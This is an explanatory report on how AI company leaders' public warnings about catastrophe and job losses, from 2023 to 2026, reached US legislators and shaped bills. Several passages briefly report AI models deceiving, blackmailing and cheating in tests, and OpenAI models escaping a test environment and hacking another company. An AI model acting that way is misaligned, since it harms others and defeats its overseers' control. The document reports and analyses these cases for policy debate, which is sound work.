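# Public and private warnings about AI risk by the leaders of AI companies, and their effect on legislators

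## The companies, the legislators and the question

Since 2023 the people who run the leading artificial intelligence companies have warned that their own technology could cause mass death, escape human control or eliminate jobs faster than workers can find new ones. They have given these warnings in interviews, essays, open letters and testimony, and several have asked governments to regulate the industry. They and their staff also talk to legislators in private. People disagree about how these public and private communications have affected legislatures. The US Congress is the main case because the companies are American or have an American parent.

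### The companies and their leaders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that run on them. Few companies can build it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) put the number of frontier labs at roughly five in June 2026. The count depends on how one defines a frontier lab, and six companies come up most often.

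Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Greg Brockman is its president. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Sundar Pichai is Google's chief executive. At Meta, the owner of Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg shares the public role with his 29-year-old chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) covers the two men's account of how a single phone call led to the company's AI division. Meta is a recent addition to this list. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reports that in October 2026 it launched models that it says can compete at the frontier. Elon Musk's xAI merged with his rocket company SpaceX early in 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI that July, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*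 (Moon, 2026), though most people still use the old name. Mustafa Suleyman heads Microsoft AI, which develops Microsoft's models.

All of these people are developer leaders, meaning chief executives, founders or other senior executives of a company that builds frontier AI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs the chips, is a borderline case who often attends the same meetings. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that he was at the White House in late September 2026 with Musk, Brockman, Amodei, Zuckerberg and Pichai. Nvidia also signed the voluntary safety accord that President Trump published on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the other signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and does not include Microsoft.

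The warnings concern two kinds of harm. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or loss of human control through AI, whether a person misuses the system or the system acts on its own. An example is a model that helps someone with no laboratory training make a biological weapon. Labour risk is the risk that AI removes jobs faster than workers can find others. If AI agents took over most bookkeeping within two years, for example, a bookkeeper who lost her job would find that other firms had stopped hiring bookkeepers too.

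Leaders of AI companies do not agree on either extinction risk or jobs. Suleyman told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that "we don't want to create something that we can't control", yet he dismissed the view of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, that the odds of AI wiping out humanity are above one in ten. *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) reported that Suleyman had reversed an earlier claim about jobs and now expected AI to automate mundane tasks over the next 18 months, without replacing white-collar workers. Legislators who want to know what the companies think therefore have to consider each company separately and check when it stated its view.

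The law defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than the executives do. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two best-known state laws on frontier AI, define it by death, serious injury or property damage arising from a single incident. A federal draft of June 2026 left out the single-incident condition, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out, so harm that builds up over many small incidents could count. Mass layoffs fall outside both definitions. A legislature could therefore fully accept the warnings of catastrophe and pass a strong safety law without addressing the warnings about jobs.

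Legislators have to listen to the companies partly because they have few other ways of learning what happens inside them. In a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September 2026, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight into what these models can ...".

### How a bill moves, and who controls the calendar

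A bill begins when a member of the House or Senate introduces it, which is much easier than getting it passed. Sponsors often seek reactions first by releasing an outline or a discussion draft, which has no formal standing. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a long draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Seven weeks later, which is quick for Congress, they introduced its frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office listed four further sponsors, two from each party, in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*.

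The bill then goes to a committee that specialises in its subject. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides whether to hold a hearing and whether to schedule a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. If the chair does nothing, the bill usually dies, and most bills die this way. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September 2026. In the February entries of the law firm Steptoe's (2026) AI bill tracker, a bill on federal officials' use of AI-generated content and another on AI scams had no status beyond "Introduced", though both had sponsors from each party.

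A bill that passes committee needs time on the floor, where the whole chamber debates and votes. The majority's leaders decide which bills get it. In the House, a simple majority can pass a bill. In the Senate, it normally takes 60 of the 100 members to end debate, so a minority can block most legislation. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then signs or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress, and its sponsors must start again. The current Congress ends in early January 2027.

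Who needs persuading depends a good deal on who controls the legislative calendar. In September 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had an AI bill but no power to put it to a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described them pressing congressional leaders to hold one. The coalition behind the ARI letter likewise addressed it to the majority leader, John Thune, and the minority leader, Chuck Schumer. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson had largely deferred to the White House on AI, according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026). A warning that convinces two hundred ordinary members may therefore achieve less than one that convinces a committee chair or a party leader. Many of those posts change hands in January, when the Democrats take control of Congress.

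### Why states legislate, and what preemption does

Congress has a long record of not regulating technology. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group that Schumer had formed recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards. ABC News noted that little followed. A bipartisan bill on children's safety online has stalled repeatedly.

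States can act without waiting for Congress because the Constitution leaves them broad power to legislate for the safety of their residents. In California and New York, one party holds both chambers and the governorship, which removes several of the obstacles a federal bill faces. A governor can still veto a bill, as California's Gavin Newsom did in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have made AI developers liable for certain harms. The bills that followed in California and New York, which became SB 53 and the RAISE Act, dropped its most disputed provisions and concentrated on transparency, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described while both were pending. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found an emerging consensus among regulators that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

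The companies have noticed that laws pass more easily in the states than in Congress. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Axios in *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* that OpenAI was promoting its economic proposals in the states because they had a better chance there. Anthropic has backed state transparency bills while asking for a federal standard.

A federal standard raises the question of preemption, which analysts at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) define as the ability of federal law to supersede state rules on certain issues. A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also expressly bar states from legislating on a subject. A federal law can set a floor, which every company must meet and states may raise, or a ceiling, which overrides stricter state rules. A weak federal law with a firm ceiling can leave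 companies with fewer obligations than they had before.

The 2026 proposals became much narrower on this point. The June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to the title of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By FAI's reading, July's FRONTIER Act would have preempted new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while mostly leaving states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI.

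Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for a national industry and fear that state regulation will slow AI development. Opponents object to what states would lose in exchange. Public Citizen, a consumer group, told Gizmodo that states had led in addressing AI harms and that Congress was "proposing to take those tools away". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

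An AI company leader's call for "federal regulation" is hard to interpret without the details, because it could mean a demanding national law or a mild one that overrides the demanding laws of California and New York.

In early December 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act. The last was a discussion draft that its sponsors had announced two weeks before in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Each of the three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

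### The argument in four premises

The claim that developer leaders' warnings change the law breaks down into four premises:

1. The warnings reach legislators.
2. Legislators find them credible.
3. This makes legislators give the subject more attention than they otherwise would.
4. That attention changes what legislators propose and what they pass.

Premises 2 to 4 each describe what follows once the previous step has happened, so any one of the four can be false while the others are true. Because the conclusion depends on all four, someone who is 80 percent confident of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 41 percent confident of the conclusion.

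A long essay or podcast interview may never reach a committee chair, or may reach them only as one line in a staff briefing that leaves out the request for regulation. If warnings were failing in this way, members would be unable to say what Amodei or Altman has asked for, and hearings would draw entirely on other witnesses. Warnings could also influence legislators indirectly, through the public. Lehane told Axios that politicians mostly follow voters and move fast once they see where voters stand. If he is right, a warning could influence a legislator who never heard it, provided it reached and convinced enough constituents.

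Legislators may also discount the warnings as advertising for a powerful product or as an attempt by the industry to write its own rules. Hostile questioning and bills that draw nothing from what the executives said would be signs of this. But people can believe in the danger without trusting the executives who warn of it. The ARI letter called the risks catastrophic and "plausibly existential", which is close to what some developer leaders say, but it based this on recent incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and added that the companies could not be trusted to set the rules.

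An effect on attention is harder to establish, because the third premise compares what happened with what would have happened anyway. Legislators might fully believe the warnings and still spend their time on the budget, or their attention might rise for some other reason. Bullock dated a marked shift in the policy debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability in cyberattack and defence. Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September after its AI system had hacked another company. It is not obvious that a warning caused either the shift or the investigation. Mythos is especially hard to classify, since Anthropic's announcement was both a warning and a demonstration of the danger.

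Finally, attention may lead to more hearings and bills without changing the law. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed Congress's unfinished business for the Associated Press and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that in late September 2026, amid warnings of an existential threat, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a weak one on electricity costs. Axios drew the cynical conclusion that companies can propose sweeping ideas they know will fail and "still claim they warned Washington".

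The fourth premise can also be partly true. Hashim and colleagues observed that within a few months politicians' vague statements about AI had turned into concrete bill text, some of it stricter than anything Congress had seen before. Legislators had changed what they proposed, but passing such bills into law would need a committee vote, floor time in both chambers and a president willing to sign.

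## Public warnings of catastrophe, 2023 to August 2026

Legislators can act more easily on a warning that includes the harm the speaker expects, its likelihood or timing, and the law the speaker wants. Leaders of AI companies have seldom given all three together. In 2023, for example, Amodei gave a probability of catastrophe on a podcast but left it out of his written testimony to the Senate.

### 2023: a licence, a sentence and a forecast

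On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. According to the committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he first suggested that the government "might consider" licensing and testing for models above some threshold of capability. He became more definite when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for specific rules in plain English. Altman said he would create an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He would also set tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers, and have independent experts audit the results.

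He did not want licences for the models of 2023. He told Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he was thinking of a time when artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near, and that this might be a long way off. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

Altman was much vaguer about the danger than about the agency he wanted to prevent it. Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, read out an earlier remark in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind and asked for his biggest nightmare, and Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry who was testifying beside him, said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what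 was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in many ways. He did not mention extinction in that answer.

The request still impressed the senators. Senator Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them". Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, got Altman to agree that an agency should issue licences and be able to revoke them. The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing.

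Most of the questions, however, concerned more immediate problems. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked who would pay songwriters when a model imitates Garth Brooks, and Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota had found that ChatGPT gave a made-up address for a polling place. Kennedy came closest to raising extinction when he asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could kill everyone. The companies also gave conflicting advice. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules like those European lawmakers were preparing.

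Two weeks later Altman did sign a statement that used the word "extinction". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other signatories included Amodei, Hassabis, Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The center wanted to open up discussion and make widely known how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The statement gave no probability or date and did not ask for a law, so people could sign it whether they put the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent, and whether they favoured a licensing agency or no new law.

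Amodei was far more specific when he testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee on 25 July. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, called the risk to humanity "at least potentially real" but too abstract to legislate on directly. He wanted senators to concentrate on the next two to three years. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that aren't on Google or in textbooks. Models could then supply some of these steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued at the same rate, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models without safeguards would supply all of them within two to three years.

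This forecast was easier to check than most warnings about AI because it had a date and described a capability that outsiders could test for. It is still hard to judge, because Amodei made it conditional on a lack of safeguards and Anthropic had already added some. In June 2026, he was still writing that biological risks "may soon follow".

He wanted Congress to make developers test new models during training and before release, and to keep any model that failed off the market. He proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, oversee the testing, with more money for research on how to test. He also asked for tighter security along the supply chain, from chip-making machines to the stored models. He told the senators that such standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

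Amodei did not give his estimate of the overall odds of catastrophe in the testimony. In 2023 he put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at about 10 to 25 percent on *The Logan Bartlett Show*, a podcast (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, *Affirmative safety*, 2024). In July of that year he said there was a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%", that AI would go wrong (Fortune, 2023). In September 2025 he told an audience in Washington there was a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). He described the bad outcome differently each time, so the figures do not show that he had become more worried. Musk has put the risk of extinction as high as 20 percent (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026).

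### What the Senate did with the warnings

The July hearing was the Senate Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI in 2023, according to *The Future is Here* (2023), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring. Senator Richard Blumenthal repeated the warning in his own words, telling people to "beware of what it will do if we don't do something to control it". But his office's account of the hearing, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, began with election security, although Amodei had asked the senators to look at biology.

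How much of this attention the executives caused is uncertain. Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said in May that the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the public was not yet widely aware of the technology. ChatGPT might have led to hearings regardless of what Altman and Amodei said.

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law under which an independent body would license the developers of the most advanced models. This was close to Altman's request, but neither chamber voted on a licensing law. Schumer, then the majority leader, instead ran nine closed forums that autumn with Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four senators published a policy roadmap in May 2024.

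In the roadmap, which is best known for its spending target, the four senators encouraged committees to develop an analytical framework for deciding when the government should require a model to be evaluated before release, but they did not recommend requiring evaluations. In the year after Altman's testimony, the Senate's leading proposal had gone from an agency that could shut a developer down to this framework. Most of the senators' other recommendations also encouraged committees to consider or develop legislation, which left the decision with the committee chairs. The Senate Commerce Committee approved several AI bills that July, but Congress passed no law regulating frontier models before its term ended in January 2025.

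### 2025: the companies ask for less

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing about winning the AI race. The committee's chair, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow Europe into heavy-handed prior approval of AI. Altman, who had proposed prior approval himself two years earlier, said it would be "disastrous".

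Altman's positions in 2023 and 2025 do not strictly contradict each other. In 2023 he wanted licences only above a threshold of capability, while in 2025 Cruz asked him about a broad European-style regime. But OpenAI's models had become much more capable by then, which by Altman's 2023 reasoning strengthened the case for a licence. Both times he agreed with the senator questioning him, first Graham and then Cruz, so it is hard to know how firmly he held either view. He did, however, raise licensing in his 2023 opening statement, before anyone asked about it.

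Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, and many Republicans came to believe that safety rules would help China. Amodei still warned of catastrophe but asked for less than he had in 2023. Anthropic supported transparency laws, which do not give anyone the power to stop a model's release.

In June 2025, Amodei argued in the *New York Times* against a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House had passed as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Republican governors and child-safety groups had also fought it, so the vote is weak evidence of Amodei's influence.

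Rivals also questioned Amodei's motives. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang and others had accused him of thinking that only he could build AI safely and of wanting to control the industry for that reason. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie." He said he felt the urgency of getting AI's benefits to people because his father had died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 to roughly 95 percent within a few years.

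### Amodei's two essays of 2026

On 26 January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology: Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI*. He asked readers to imagine powerful AI as a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing around 2027. He warned that these AI systems might turn on humanity, or might obey a terrorist or a dictator. Even if they did neither, they might put much of the workforce out of a job or change the world too fast for societies to stay stable. He thought AI this powerful could be as little as one to two years away, but could also take considerably longer.

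Amodei's argument about loss of control was more careful than the news coverage suggested. He disagreed with people who hold that AI cannot rebel because developers train it to obey, since developers had already observed models deceiving, blackmailing and cheating. He also disagreed with people who hold that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He thought they had mistaken a vague conceptual argument for proof, and that real models behave in messier and more varied ways than they assume. He argued that training is unpredictable, that some of the strange behaviour it produces will be persistent and destructive, and that this behaviour becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. He called this a real risk "with a measurable probability" but gave no number.

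After all this, he asked only for limited rules, and pointed to SB 53 and the RAISE Act as the right kind. He thought stronger measures should wait for stronger evidence of imminent danger, because regulation often backfires and extreme proposals provoke a backlash. He thought that had happened after 2023, when some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, and that by 2025 the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions. Waiting for evidence is sensible if legislatures can respond quickly once it arrives, but it is much harder to justify for someone who thinks the danger may be a year or two away and Congress needs several years to act.

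Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), whose writers had an advance copy of the 38-page essay, opened with Amodei's warning of a "real danger" of civilisation-level damage. Anyone who followed the story through the news saw the warning before any of the case for limited rules.

By June, Amodei thought the evidence justified going beyond transparency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that Mythos had proved beyond doubt that AI models were now strategically important tools. He expected biological risks soon and thought serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind.

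He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outside testers would examine every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release, subject to protections against political favouritism. The testers could work for a federal agency or for private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

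Amodei also said Anthropic had helped pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315. He praised two pending federal bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a good first step towards keeping advanced chips and chip-making equipment from adversaries. Alongside the essay, Anthropic published its own legislative proposal on model testing.

He explained the earlier restraint partly by saying that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had seen this with its own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up most of the compliance work. But in July 2023 he had asked the Senate to require models to pass tests before release, which is much closer to his position in June 2026 than to the transparency laws in between. He also admitted a political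 reason, writing that the milder measures had "felt like all that was possible". A leader may therefore limit his public requests to what he thinks can pass, so legislators cannot take them as a full account of what he thinks is necessary.

### A letter on DNA and three plans for a regulator

In early June 2026, Altman, Amodei and Suleyman signed an open letter to Congress about synthetic DNA and RNA, along with dozens of experts in the life sciences and national security (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). Laboratories can order this material by post, and many sellers voluntarily check whether an order could help someone make a pathogen. The signatories asked Congress to make these checks compulsory and to require sellers to keep records for investigators. They saw a "real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers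 that have kept bad actors from biological weapons, but gave no probability or date.

Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Klobuchar had already introduced a bill for this in February, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. The letter therefore cannot have caused the bill, though it could have helped it advance. Josh Wentzel of FAI, one of the two think tanks that organised the letter, called the measure "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". It would also cost the AI companies little, because the duty would fall on the firms that sell DNA. Some of those firms, including Twist Bioscience, also signed the letter.

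Altman and Hassabis also attended that year's G7 summit with Trump, where they had access to heads of government rather than legislators. On 14 July Hassabis published a plan for a Frontier AI Standards Body, which the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. Developers would at first submit models for review voluntarily, but review could later become a condition of selling a model. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised the plan.

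A July column in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* series compared Hassabis's proposal with Amodei's essay and an article by Altman in the *Financial Times*. All three men wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and all cited cyberattacks and biological weapons. Each preferred American leadership to a patchwork of state or foreign rules. They disagreed about who should have the final say. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, while Hassabis would start with a voluntary system. Altman proposed an American-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

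The three leaders had not agreed on whether testing should be compulsory or who could stop a release, and a bill has to specify both. Their proposals also did not start the federal drafting, since Obernolte and Trahan's draft came out before Hassabis published his proposal. During the same weeks, the White House twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models without new legislation.

### Zuckerberg and Huang

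The leaders of Meta and Nvidia fear a different danger, that a few companies and governments could end up controlling the most powerful AI. They think testing and licensing rules could help bring this about. They want to spread the technology, largely through open weights. This means publishing the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can download, change and run it.

On 24 July Huang argued that open models give American developers and security specialists more tools for defence, and he promoted an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, that made the case at greater length. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* credits him with rallying Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind the letter, but Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says that Microsoft led the effort and that 235 companies signed. The signatories pointed out that criminals can break into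 closed models and that these models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They argued that if the whole economy depends on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure, and that a broad community can look for weaknesses in open models and build safeguards.

Zuckerberg wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* four days later. According to Semafor, he argued that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions" and was surprised to find the discussion "so filled with doom". He wanted everyone to have a "personal superintelligence", which he saw as protection against a handful of companies and governments controlling the future.

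Amodei shares part of this worry. His June essay warns that companies can capture the state or come to behave like one, and gives the East India Company as an example. He proposes checks on both companies and governments. He objects to releasing dangerous capabilities because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Anthropic said on 27 July that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but it wanted compulsory safety testing and a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The open-weights letter had defended distillation as a normal technique.

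Huang's argument for openness is much stronger for cyberattacks than for engineered pathogens. In software, wide access may well help defenders, who can use a model to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Amodei noted that in biology the attacker has a strong advantage, and a working vaccine takes far longer to distribute than a software patch. Legislators who oppose mandatory testing can now quote the head of Nvidia or Meta against the head of Anthropic.

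### "Pacing the Frontier"

On the day Zuckerberg's article appeared, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this progress, meaning to slow the rate at which frontier models become more capable, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

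*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) names Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, although Meta had just complained about talk of doom. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company.

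The companies went to the government because of a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes. Everyone may be safer if all the developers slow down together, but each has a commercial reason to continue whatever its rivals do, because it loses ground if it slows down alone and gains ground if only the others slow down. An outside authority can change this by binding them all at once and checking that they comply. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Altman told reporters at the Capitol on 29 July that he had discussed with the White House the need for pacing. OpenAI wrote in its blueprint for a federal framework that democratic governments must determine the rules and safeguards, not private companies alone.

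The number of signatures is less impressive as a measure of staff opinion. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a long commentary on the statement, includes a tally that compares the signatures with employee numbers from LinkedIn. By that count, about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, not heard of the statement or worried about their jobs. The seniority of the signatories is better evidence, since it shows that several people who direct the research were willing to say this publicly.

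Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the text was too soft. Its opening words are that a good future is possible but "not guaranteed". Soares objected that this was a mild way to describe a dispute in which some experts put the chance of destroying civilisation at a few percent and others put it above 90. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought it had to be, so that people with very different estimates could sign the same request.

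New York legislators made a similar demand of the companies themselves. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in early September, they called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once, with independent verification, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. The companies had asked the government to move first because none of them could risk doing so. Geoff Penington, one of the OpenAI signatories, had also pointed out that an agreement among competitors to slow down would raise antitrust problems.

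### Which warnings came with a bill

| Statement | Harm | Probability or date | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman to the Senate, May 2023 | "Significant harm", unspecified | None | Licensing agency, tests, audits |
| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | Extinction | None | None |
| Amodei to the Senate, July 2023 | Biological weapons above all | Two to three years | Compulsory tests before release |
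| Amodei's January 2026 essay | Loss of control, mass destruction, seizure of power | Powerful AI possible in one to two years | Limited rules such as SB 53 and RAISE |
| Amodei's June 2026 essay | Cyberattacks now, biology and autonomy later | Biological risks "soon" | Power to block releases; MATCH and OVERWATCH |
| DNA letter, June 2026 | Biological weapons | None | Compulsory screening of DNA orders |
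| Hassabis's plan, July 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological weapons | Imminent | Standards body, voluntary at first |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | AI research outruns human control | None | International tools for slowing down |

The extinction statement and the probabilities that Amodei and Musk gave in interviews were warnings without requests. Altman's and Amodei's testimony, Hassabis's plan and *Pacing the Frontier* all contained requests, but legislators would have had to turn them into bill text. Broad coalitions tended to support vaguely worded statements. The DNA letter is the exception. Three rival companies supported a precise measure in it, perhaps because other firms would have to carry it out.

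Of these statements, only Amodei's June essay and the DNA letter corresponded to particular bills then pending in Congress. MATCH and OVERWATCH would restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment, and the Cotton–Klobuchar bill would regulate sales of DNA. None of the three would stop an AI company from releasing a dangerous model. To address such releases, Amodei offered Congress Anthropic's own proposal, which no member had yet introduced as a bill.

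## Public warnings about jobs, and what legislators did with them

In an Axios interview published on 28 May 2025, Amodei said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. He expected losses in technology, finance, law and consulting, among other fields. The numbers are distinctive enough to recognise in speeches and documents that don't mention him.

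### The forecast and its revisions

Amodei did not say how likely this was. In one future he described, doctors can cure cancer, the economy grows by 10 percent a year and a fifth of people have no job. Axios reported that he and others feared companies would first stop creating new positions, then stop filling vacancies, and finally replace their remaining workers with AI agents. The first two stages involve no layoffs, so the public might not notice until very late.

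He told Axios that "most of them are unaware that this is about to happen". The quotation follows a passage about lawmakers, chief executives and workers, so "them" could refer to any of these groups. The reporters themselves wrote that lawmakers "don't get it or don't believe it".

Amodei also floated a remedy, which he called a token tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Each time a company made money from someone using its model, perhaps 3 percent of that revenue would go to the government for redistribution. He pointed out that this was against his own economic interest. The interview therefore gave legislators a harm, a timeframe and a tentative policy to consider.

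Amodei repeated the warning in Washington that September, with more doubt. He said at an Axios event that with technology improving so fast "you can't be sure", but that he thought the outcome likely enough that Anthropic had to speak about it. He expected that the government would have to support people during the transition, and again suggested taxing AI companies. According to the news site Work Shift, he and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy work, spent the week making this case around the capital. Some Democrats in Congress agreed with them, but Republicans seemed harder to persuade. Jacob Helberg, whom Trump had nominated to a senior post at the State Department, said at the Axios event that people who lost their jobs were more resourceful than this approach assumed. Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025) placed Amodei and Helberg at opposite ends of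 the argument.

Amodei repeated the forecast at Davos in January 2026. By March he was avoiding specific predictions, according to *New college grad unemployment will spike to 35% in 2 years* (Munis, 2026), which cited a January essay in which he called the coming disruption "unusually painful". The change probably came a little after January, since he was still making the forecast at Davos that month.

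Amodei shifted more clearly on 5 May 2026, when he appeared beside Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei now talked about the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist, observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper power. If AI makes lawyers ten times as productive, legal work may become so cheap that people buy far more of it, and the number of lawyers need not fall. Amodei said that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people do the other 10 percent, which expands to fill their time.

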